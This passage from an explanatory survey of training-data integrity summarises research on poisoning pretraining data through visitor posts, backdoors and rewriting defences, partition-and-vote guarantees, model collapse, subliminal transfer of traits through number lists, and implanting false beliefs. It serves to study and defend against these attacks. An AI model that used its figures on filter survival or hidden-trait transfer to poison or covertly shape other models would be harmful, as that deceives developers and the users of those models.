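Anthropic also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any chosen document into a training set. Developers discard most of what they collect from the web. The experiment couldn't test this argument, because the researchers put the documents in the training set themselves.

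### How much planted text survives cleaning?

In July 2026, a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI estimated how much gets through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered text that members of the public post on other people's web pages. They did not post anything on real sites. They inserted test passages into stored copies of pages and ran these through the open cleaning recipe behind Dolma 3, a public collection of training text. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

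- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned carried text posted by visitors.
- The program that turns a page into plain text kept the inserted passage in 71.9% of cases.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters.

The product is 0.13%. Once a passage is on a page, most of the loss happens at the filters. Rules on length, repetition, blocked sites and the like let 28.8% of documents through, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the rest, or about 5.5% overall. These filters apply to whole documents and weren't designed to find planted text. Pages with their original visitor posts passed at a rate of 7.2%, so the filters barely distinguished between planted and ordinary posts.

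At a survival rate of 0.13%, someone who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the final collection. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million attempts, which allows for a lower rate, and consider that feasible with automated posting. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The estimate is probably high. It counts every page with visitor posts as open to an attacker, although many sites block automated posting in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. In the researchers' breakdown, fewer than a quarter of these pages accepted posts from people without an account. The estimate also covers only one way of cleaning the data, and the large companies do not publish theirs. Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but they almost never reach the extracted text, and Graf and colleagues ruled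 them out as a route for attack.

They then checked whether such text changes a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Then they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time. Graf and colleagues set the planted text as a share of all tokens, but the absolute amount follows from the size of each model, since they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Four of their runs make a useful comparison:

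| Parameters | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects even when its share of the training data differed tenfold, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. Fine-tuning on clean examples then removed much of the shift, especially in the larger model. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of 2 to 3 points remained, which may be partly noise. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to be a fair defence against a planted opinion, at least in small models. A backdoor might well be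 more durable, because clean examples don't contain its trigger.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's feedback votes can also shift a model's behaviour for everyone.

### Filtering and rewriting

Developers could defend against planted text by filtering it out before training. Graf and colleagues suggest dropping visitors' posts or judging them separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that anyone can add to, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. They tested none of these ideas, and dropping visitors' posts would also throw away a great deal of honest discussion.

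Developers can also have a language model rewrite each document before training, as some already do to improve the quality of web text. Graf and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase documents paragraph by paragraph. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, so the attack that Souly and colleagues studied would probably have failed. But planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. This is expected, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and the rewriting model has no independent way to check a claim.

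In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a model to rewrite fine-tuning data. With each training example, they gave the rewriting model a few similar examples from a harmless collection to steer it towards safe wording. They planted five kinds of backdoor in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often the trigger produced harmful answers.

| Defence | Average success of the attacks |
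|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Best defence without rewriting | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without harmless examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |

Rewriting with harmless examples increased the total running time in the test by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, and did not lower average scores on seven standard tests. Rewriting also helped against harmful examples that had no trigger. When these made up 2% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with rose from 2.1% to 72%. After rewriting, the share was 33.4%.

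These are large improvements, but an attacker can still use a backdoor that works three times in ten. Halloran and Bhatt tested only small fine-tuning sets, and rewriting trillions of tokens would take far more compute. The developer also has to trust the rewriting model, which can pass on its own traits through the text it writes.

### Splitting the data and voting

Filtering and rewriting make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method with a guarantee for programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. The developer divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on each new input.

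A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on the example's content. Inserting or deleting an example therefore affects only one group, and so only one model and at most one vote. If the assignment depended on the order of the examples, one extra example at the top of the list could move all the others into different groups.

Take 50 models, of which 40 vote that an image shows a stop sign and 10 that it shows a speed limit. Each inserted or deleted example can at worst move one vote from the stop sign to the speed limit, which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 30, so after 15 such changes the vote stands at 25 to 25. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the answer is

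$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of whichever category comes first in a fixed list. If the stop sign comes first, it still wins at 25 to 25 and the guarantee covers 15 changes. If the speed limit comes first, the runner-up counts as having one extra vote and the guarantee covers 14. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so in both cases the guarantee covers seven altered examples.

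The guarantee holds regardless of how clever the attacker is or what the examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the models if they were trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each of the 50 models learns from a fiftieth of the data. In Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 500 inserted images for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it covered nine. The number of changes covered can never exceed half the number of models, so a guarantee against 500 needs at least 1,000 models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which leaves at most 60 for each model. That is apparently enough to learn to read digits tolerably well, but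 far too few to learn to recognise animals and vehicles in photographs.

If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantee is stronger and covers more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10. Each model can then learn from all the images and needs to ignore only the labels outside its own group.

This kind of guarantee is hard to get for language models. Protecting against 250 corrupted documents would take at least 500 models, and all of them would have to agree. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 500 groups would leave 520 million in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. All 500 models would have to run for every request. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, and two models asked for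 a paragraph will rarely write the same one.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens this method's guarantee by giving each piece of data to several models, which means training several times as many. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a data set of $N$. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn efficiently from little data.

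The limit of $N/n$ rises with the size of the data set, so a developer who collects ten times as much data could in principle tolerate ten times as many poisoned documents. To do so, the developer would have to split the data and accept models much weaker than one trained on all of it. An ordinary model gets no such benefit, since the 250 documents worked however much clean text Souly and colleagues added.

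## Is it safe to train on text and labels written by other models?

When developers have a model rewrite documents, as Halloran and Bhatt did to weaken backdoors, they replace text from unknown people with text from a known model. Developers also use model output for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes a demand for training text that far exceeds the supply of high-quality human writing, and synthetic data, or data generated by a model, helps fill the gap. A large model may write practice questions for a smaller one, rate answers in place of hired raters, or label examples.

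Model-written labels can be better than human ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people and language models judge whether the word "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, agreed with Hartmann's own labels 94.5% of the time. A majority vote of 48 people agreed with them 86.2% of the time, and only one of the 73 human annotators did better than the model.

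However, the model made no errors on the plural "they", by far the most common use, and made most of its errors on the rare use for one specific person. Hartmann's instructions also contained an inconsistency, which the models applied as written. The human annotators' apparent mistakes revealed it, and Hartmann revised the categories.

### Model output that nobody ordered

People also publish chatbot text on the web, where developers collect it along with other text. These pages are hard to count because programs meant to detect machine-written text are unreliable even on long passages. Researchers know somewhat more about chatbot use among crowd workers, whom developers and scientists pay for small tasks through online platforms.

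Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. Researchers with more than five years of experience reported this more often (60%). Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without marking them. These answers can end up in training data, since 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourced text to train models. The survey doesn't measure how many workers used a language model, and the other 56 researchers may have received model-written answers without noticing.

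*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimates how many crowd workers use language models to answer surveys. Xu and Malkin recorded what 250 people did while they filled in a survey about drones. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

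Xu and Malkin had no ground truth to check these figures against. Their method misses a worker who retypes a chatbot's answer and wrongly flags one who drafts answers in a word processor. Some of the 38.8% on Mechanical Turk who said they had used AI may have been clicking at random. The groups were small, about 50 people each, so the 8% was four people. The gap between the platforms is still too wide for these weaknesses to explain.

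Other signs are weaker still. Nearly two thirds of the researchers who had seen chatbot answers named unusually fast completion as a sign, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant. Banning copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29.4% of the answers were then useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that operate a web browser. One of them, Anthropic's Claude, typed its answers instead of pasting them, but the lack of ordinary keystrokes made it detectable.

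The suspected chatbot answers also resembled one another. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, and six of those 16 chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

### How a model forgets

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the loop:

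1. Developers train a model on real data.
2. The model generates new data.
3. Some or all of that output goes into the training data for the next model, and the process repeats.

Suppose the real data are 10,000 documents, each about one subject. An ideal model learns each subject's share exactly. It then writes 10,000 new documents, choosing the subject of each at random according to those shares, and the next model learns only from these.

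A subject with a single document comes up once on average, but 37% of the time it doesn't come up. The next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model will write about it. If it survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation.

| Documents on the subject at the start | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
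| 20 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 3% |

Common subjects remain, but their shares drift. A subject that fills half the collection typically gains or loses about half a percentage point per generation, and the next model starts from the new share. After ten generations, the subject will typically be about 1.6 points from its true share.

Real models' own errors add to this. If each model wrote about rare subjects 10% less often than they appeared in its training data, their share would fall to 35% of its original level after ten generations.

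Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. They found that repeated training on unfiltered model output moved the models away from the original data and made whole kinds of output disappear, as Yi, Liu and colleagues recount in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025).

### Keeping the real data

In the example, each generation throws away the previous generation's data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, studied what happens when developers keep all earlier data and add to it. According to Yi and colleagues, this keeps the errors from growing without limit.

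The subject that fills half the collection shows why. Let $v$ be the variance (the average squared error) that comes from drawing one batch of 10,000 documents. If every batch replaces the last, each draw adds $v$, so after $k$ batches the variance is $kv$. If the developers keep everything, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the collection, so its error counts for $1/k$ as much and adds only $v/k^2$ to the variance:

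$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten batches, the typical error is 0.62 points instead of 1.6, and it never exceeds 0.64. Rare subjects also stay in the data, since the documents about them are still in the collection.

However, a model trained on the real documents alone would have a typical error of 0.5 points, so adding synthetic documents slightly increased the error. This may explain part of a disagreement in the literature. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict the finding that errors stay bounded. Yi and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of collapse. A model can have larger errors than one trained only on real data even if those errors stay bounded.

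Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already own, so the scenario in which each generation of training data replaces the last is a poor guide to what they will do. Keeping old text helps less with new subjects if machines write most of what people publish about them.

### Does checking synthetic data prevent collapse?

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, with a program, a person or another model as the verifier. Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, a verifier discards what it judges to be wrong, and the model retrains on the rest.

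Yi and colleagues' theory concerns linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. Filtering removes much of the random error, so the model often improves at first. But each round also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true value is 50, the verifier's estimate is 53, and each round halves the gap between the model and the verifier. A model that starts at 44 moves to 48.5, 50.75, 51.9 and 52.4, and continues towards 53. Its error falls from 6 to 0.75 in two rounds and then rises towards 3. A model that starts at 48 also ends up with an error close to 3, which is worse than the 2 it began with. In the theory, a stricter verifier brings the model to the same end point faster.

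They then tested this with a model that draws handwritten digits. They gave it only 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds. In each round the verifier, a program trained to tell real images from generated ones, kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real for each digit. The images deteriorated badly when the model was retrained without the verifier. Filtering brought their distance from real images down to 21.2 on a standard scale where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images.

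This is a good result for a model that started with 500 images, but the verifier had learned from 60,000 real ones. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the model's performance plateaued early or even declined. The verifier passed on information from its training images, and a developer who had those 60,000 images could have trained on them directly. The verifier also rejected more of the kinds of images that the model drew poorly, so filtering can itself remove rare cases.

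In another test, a small language model summarised news stories, and Yi and colleagues kept the summaries that shared the most words with ones written by people. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, scores fluctuated around their starting level for 15 rounds, so the model neither improved nor collapsed. This kind of filtering needs human-written references, which developers who need synthetic data often lack.

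*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset worked much better than training on unverified synthetic data, and sometimes better than using the full human-written set. Verification seems able to prevent collapse, provided that the verifier has information the model lacks and has little bias. A language model judge that accepts a third of wrong answers, like the one on MATH-500, hardly meets these conditions.

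### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A verifier looks for bad examples. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect that can occur when there are none to find, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
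2. They gave the teacher short lists of random three-digit numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

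*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' original version, students of a teacher that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and worked mathematics also transmitted traits. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers to behave badly in general, their students picked up this tendency from number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

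The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start out as the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector.

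The vector affects everything the teacher writes, so it slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. A student built on the same model can imitate those digits by learning nearly the same vector, which also changes what the student says about animals. Adding that vector to a different model's activations would have a different effect.

Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model that had no instruction, its students acquired the trait. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The account also helps explain why only some traits spread. For four of 16 animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not make the model favour the animal, and students didn't learn to favour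 it.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found it only with small add-ons. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA there too.

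How often a trait appears also depends on the model's opening instructions. Nief and colleagues trained one student, a Qwen model, under its standard instructions. It named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under those instructions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The same student's rate was 19.9% under instructions that called it ChatGPT and 12.9% without any instructions. A developer who tests a model under one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

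Gisler and colleagues showed that the effect extends beyond numbers to ordinary sentences. Their teachers paraphrased sentences on topics such as how microscopes work, and a language model judge removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

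The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults to dolphins, including the claim that they are vicious bullies. Students trained on these paraphrases still liked dolphins more, by 18.1 points. A model that rewrites text to weaken a backdoor may add its own preferences in the same way.

### Why the producer matters

Filtering by content does little against subliminal learning. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) excluded the words on a ready-made list of 403 offensive terms from what the student learned, but five of them still became between 1,000 and 100,000 times more probable in the student's output. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either.

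Jürß and Liò had more success in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026). They compared a suspicious data set with clean answers to the same requests and looked for the topic its wording leaned towards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data. It scored 0.46 when they didn't, apparently because different models express the same bias in different words.

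*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) reports a method that finds and blocks hidden traits without harming the student model's performance on its task. The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested the method on only one 7-billion-parameter model, with traits they had planted themselves.

Developers face the most risk when they fine-tune a model on text from another copy of it, since the two share a starting point. Using a teacher from a different family removes much of the risk, but perhaps not all of it. Gisler and colleagues mention an experiment in which a trait passed between different models, although the filtered text still contained traces of the subject.

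Checking whether each example is true doesn't reveal hidden traits, because a list of random numbers contains no false statements. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. Asking a teacher model for its favourite animal takes seconds, while reading 10,000 of its number lists would not reveal the answer. But developers can test only for traits they think of, and only if they know which model produced the data. They won't know there is a model to test if a crowd worker pastes in a chatbot's answers.

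## Do models learn for themselves which sources to believe?

Most web pages have an address that shows where they came from, unlike a chatbot answer that a crowd worker pastes into a survey. People constantly rely on such information, and usually give more weight to a claim on a hospital's website than to the opposite claim in a gossip forum. Pretraining doesn't directly teach a language model to do the same, because it rewards predicting the next token equally on both pages. But claims on reliable pages tend to appear elsewhere too, so learning them helps predict other pages, and a model might pick up that pattern.

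Researchers say that a model believes a claim, or has internalised it, when it answers related questions as though the claim were true. For example, a model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would tell a tourist who wanted to see it to go to Rome.

### Learning to trust a tag

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built an artificial test of this. They used facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced the names with meaningless aliases, and fine-tuned a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

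1. In the first stage, the model sees definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz stands for Cleopatra. Separately, it sees questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". The random string "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source, and definitions with this tag always fit the answers. Definitions with a second random tag, say "asdfgh", never do. If "asdfgh abc Socrates" is in the data, the answers about abc might place him in the UK.
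2. In the second stage, the model sees only new definitions of new people, some with each tag, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "asdfgh qwe Curie". There are no questions and answers, so nothing shows whether these definitions are right.
3. The researchers then ask questions about the new aliases, and count an answer as correct if it fits the definition.

The model answered questions about people better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, and it predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though no one designed it to do so.

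Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions. It was larger when they asked the model directly who an alias stood for. But on that test, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers can't explain why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one, although the reliable tag did better than the new tag when they combined the two stages.

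They also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag's definitions were right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether each definition fitted the answers. When the good source was right for 95% of people and the bad source wrong for 95%, the model internalised the good source's false definitions more than the bad source's true ones, even though answers in the training data contradicted the false ones.

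### Why would this happen?

One proposed explanation is that a true definition of xyz and the answers to questions about xyz can push the model's parameters in the same direction during training, since learning one helps with the other. A false definition can't do this, because learning that abc is Socrates makes the answers about abc worse. If the first stage of training leaves the model in a state where anything that follows "qwerty" pushes the parameters in the same direction as the related answers, learning a new definition with that tag will also improve answers to questions the model hasn't seen.

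Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions before the second stage and found them better aligned for the reliable tag. A second measure, the distance between the pushes, did not show this pattern, probably because the pushes from the reliable tag were larger. Averaging over more examples at each training step should weaken the alignment, and it did weaken the effect, but accuracy also fell overall.

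Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with the two tags in different places and learns to retrieve them from only one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's activations. The probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias, so the model probably doesn't use the tag when it answers.

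They also found the effect in other models, including Llama 2 and an image classifier, but in the Pythia family it appeared only in models with about a billion parameters or more. It also disappeared if the real name didn't come last in the definition. All the data were artificial, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs with the text that developers use.

### Source labels in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the related question of how many facts a model can store. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, university, employer and so on. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 when they saw it 100 times.

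They then added junk until it made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. The table compares how much useful knowledge the models stored with how much they stored when trained on each useful fact 100 times without junk.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
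|---|---|---|
| Useful only | 100 | 100% |
| Useful + junk | 100 | 5% |
| Useful + junk | 300 | 33% |
| Useful + junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Useful + junk, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| Useful + junk, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |
| Useful + repetitive junk | 100 | 100% |

A model with 100 million parameters could hold about 2 million biographies, each containing roughly 48 bits of knowledge apart from the name, if its training data had no junk. With junk, it could hold about 100,000. Starting every useful biography with the same special token could raise that to about a million, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers add the domain name to all their pretraining text.

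The junk biographies were as accurate as the useful ones and differed only in appearing less often. The token indicated which facts would be repeated, and popular rumours are repeated too. The experiment shows that a model can learn which sources are worth memorising, but not that it can learn which ones are right.

Others have since tried labels on real web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's web address in front of its text sped up pretraining by up to 33%. The developers removed the addresses near the end of training so that the finished model would work without them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model given detailed labels did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one after 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata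 Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels helped on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because a model that has relied on labels gets worse at working out the topic from a few words.

These studies measured general performance. A model that scores higher on standard tests because it saw the addresses hasn't necessarily learned to discount unreliable sources. The speed-up could come entirely from knowing a page's topic.

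### Which false facts take hold

If models weighed claims carefully, it would be hard to teach them a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to do this because safety researchers sometimes need a model with a particular false belief. For each of 24 false facts, another model wrote roughly 40,000 documents that assumed the fact was true, including news articles, textbook pages and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

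One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for the temperature, and also had it write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim. Finally, they used probes on a smaller Llama model to see whether it represented the claim internally as it represents true statements.

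| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up under challenge, and the probe couldn't tell it from a true fact |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up under challenge, and the probe missed three out of five |
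| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the probe recognised it as false |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the probe recognised it as false |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The original model already found many of the claims in the first row plausible, which makes that result less impressive. In general, the more probable the original model considered a falsehood, the more effectively training instilled it.

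Thinking for longer made little difference. In one answer, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F. Larger models believed the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

Models usually adopted the beliefs after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than it takes to implant a backdoor, probably because the web is full of recipes that contradict the false temperature. The synthetic documents made up half of the fine-tuning text, so the same number scattered through a pretraining collection might well have much less effect.

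### Does it help to label a document as false?

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to see how much the apparent source mattered. They attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version, to invented ones in another, and to no named source in a third. The model believed the false fact about equally in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but that changed more than how authoritative the text seemed.

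Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the obvious errors but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The models understood the warnings, since they said no when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. They could judge a source while reading it, but they didn't apply that judgment during training.

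Slocum and colleagues did prevent the belief when they replaced the documents with example conversations, each of which began with the false facts, a statement that they were false and an instruction to pretend otherwise. Without the instruction, the trained model answered truthfully. They think the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model could copy the false facts from the instruction, so it had little to store. But that can't be the full explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false facts and didn't prevent the belief.

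These results differ from those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models did respond to the source. The difference may arise because their tags had a track record in the same training data, with hundreds of definitions that did or didn't fit the answers. A famous name on a synthetic article about cakes has a track record only in pretraining, and a weak one for that subject. The effect of the tags was also small, and thousands of documents repeating one claim could easily outweigh it.

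### Sources inside the prompt

The source of a claim matters much more when the claim appears in a model's prompt, for example in a search result. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopted the same wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief. The output of an official lookup tool was especially persuasive.

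*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source with a stated record of accuracy. The table shows how susceptible each model was by the paper's measure, in per cent.

| Model | "Correct 20% of the time" | "Correct 50% of the time" | "Correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
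| Qwen | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma responded strongly to the number and Qwen not at all, so whether a model weighs its sources depends on the model. The stated records were invented, but a model that accepted them wasn't necessarily making a mistake, because it had no way to check them.

Training can teach a model to believe most claims placed inside a special marker, even false ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside the marker. They then put false facts that the model had never seen inside the same marker in its instructions. The original model treated such a fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. That rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Words such as "false"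 and "wrong" showed up in the model's activations no more often than they did for true facts. The belief was weaker when a user pushed back, and weaker than in models trained on one fact at a time.

### When a trusted source turns unreliable

A source can become unreliable while its label stays the same. Suppose a health website is accurate for ten years, and then a new owner fills it with advertisements for useless supplements but keeps the address. If a model has learned to internalise what follows that address, the earlier articles make it more likely to internalise the supplement claims too. In the experiment with the 95% tags, the model kept trusting the good source on the people it got wrong, even though the data included contradicting answers. For a new claim there may be no contradicting text at all, as in the second stage of that experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test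 a source that changed partway through, so it is unknown how quickly a model would stop trusting one.

Labeling a whole web page by its address can also give visitors' comments the same standing as the article above them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that read images as well as text. These models rate a story's credibility partly by which news outlet it is attributed to, so someone could exploit them by putting a trusted outlet's name on false content.

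A model can learn that a source is reliable only from how well its claims fit the rest of the data, which is a poor test when many sources share a mistake. If most pages repeat a popular myth, the sites that repeat it look more reliable than the one site that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this problem, using conspiracy theories as an example. Developers can avoid it only by using evidence from outside that data, such as a small set of checked examples.

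Source labels are easy to add, and they probably help a model make better use of mixed data. They are safer if they separate an article from its comments and include the date, so that a site's later pages aren't automatically trusted as much as its earlier ones. None of these studies tested labels of that kind on a source that had become unreliable.

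## Can errors be found without knowing the right answers?

A model that rates a source by how well it fits the rest of the data is comparing unchecked claims with one another. Developers can do this deliberately by giving several people the same question, comparing each label with a model's prediction, looking for ratings that contradict each other, using a model to critique an answer, or paying raters according to how their reports relate. Each method relies on an assumption about how errors arise instead of on known correct answers.

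### Asking several people

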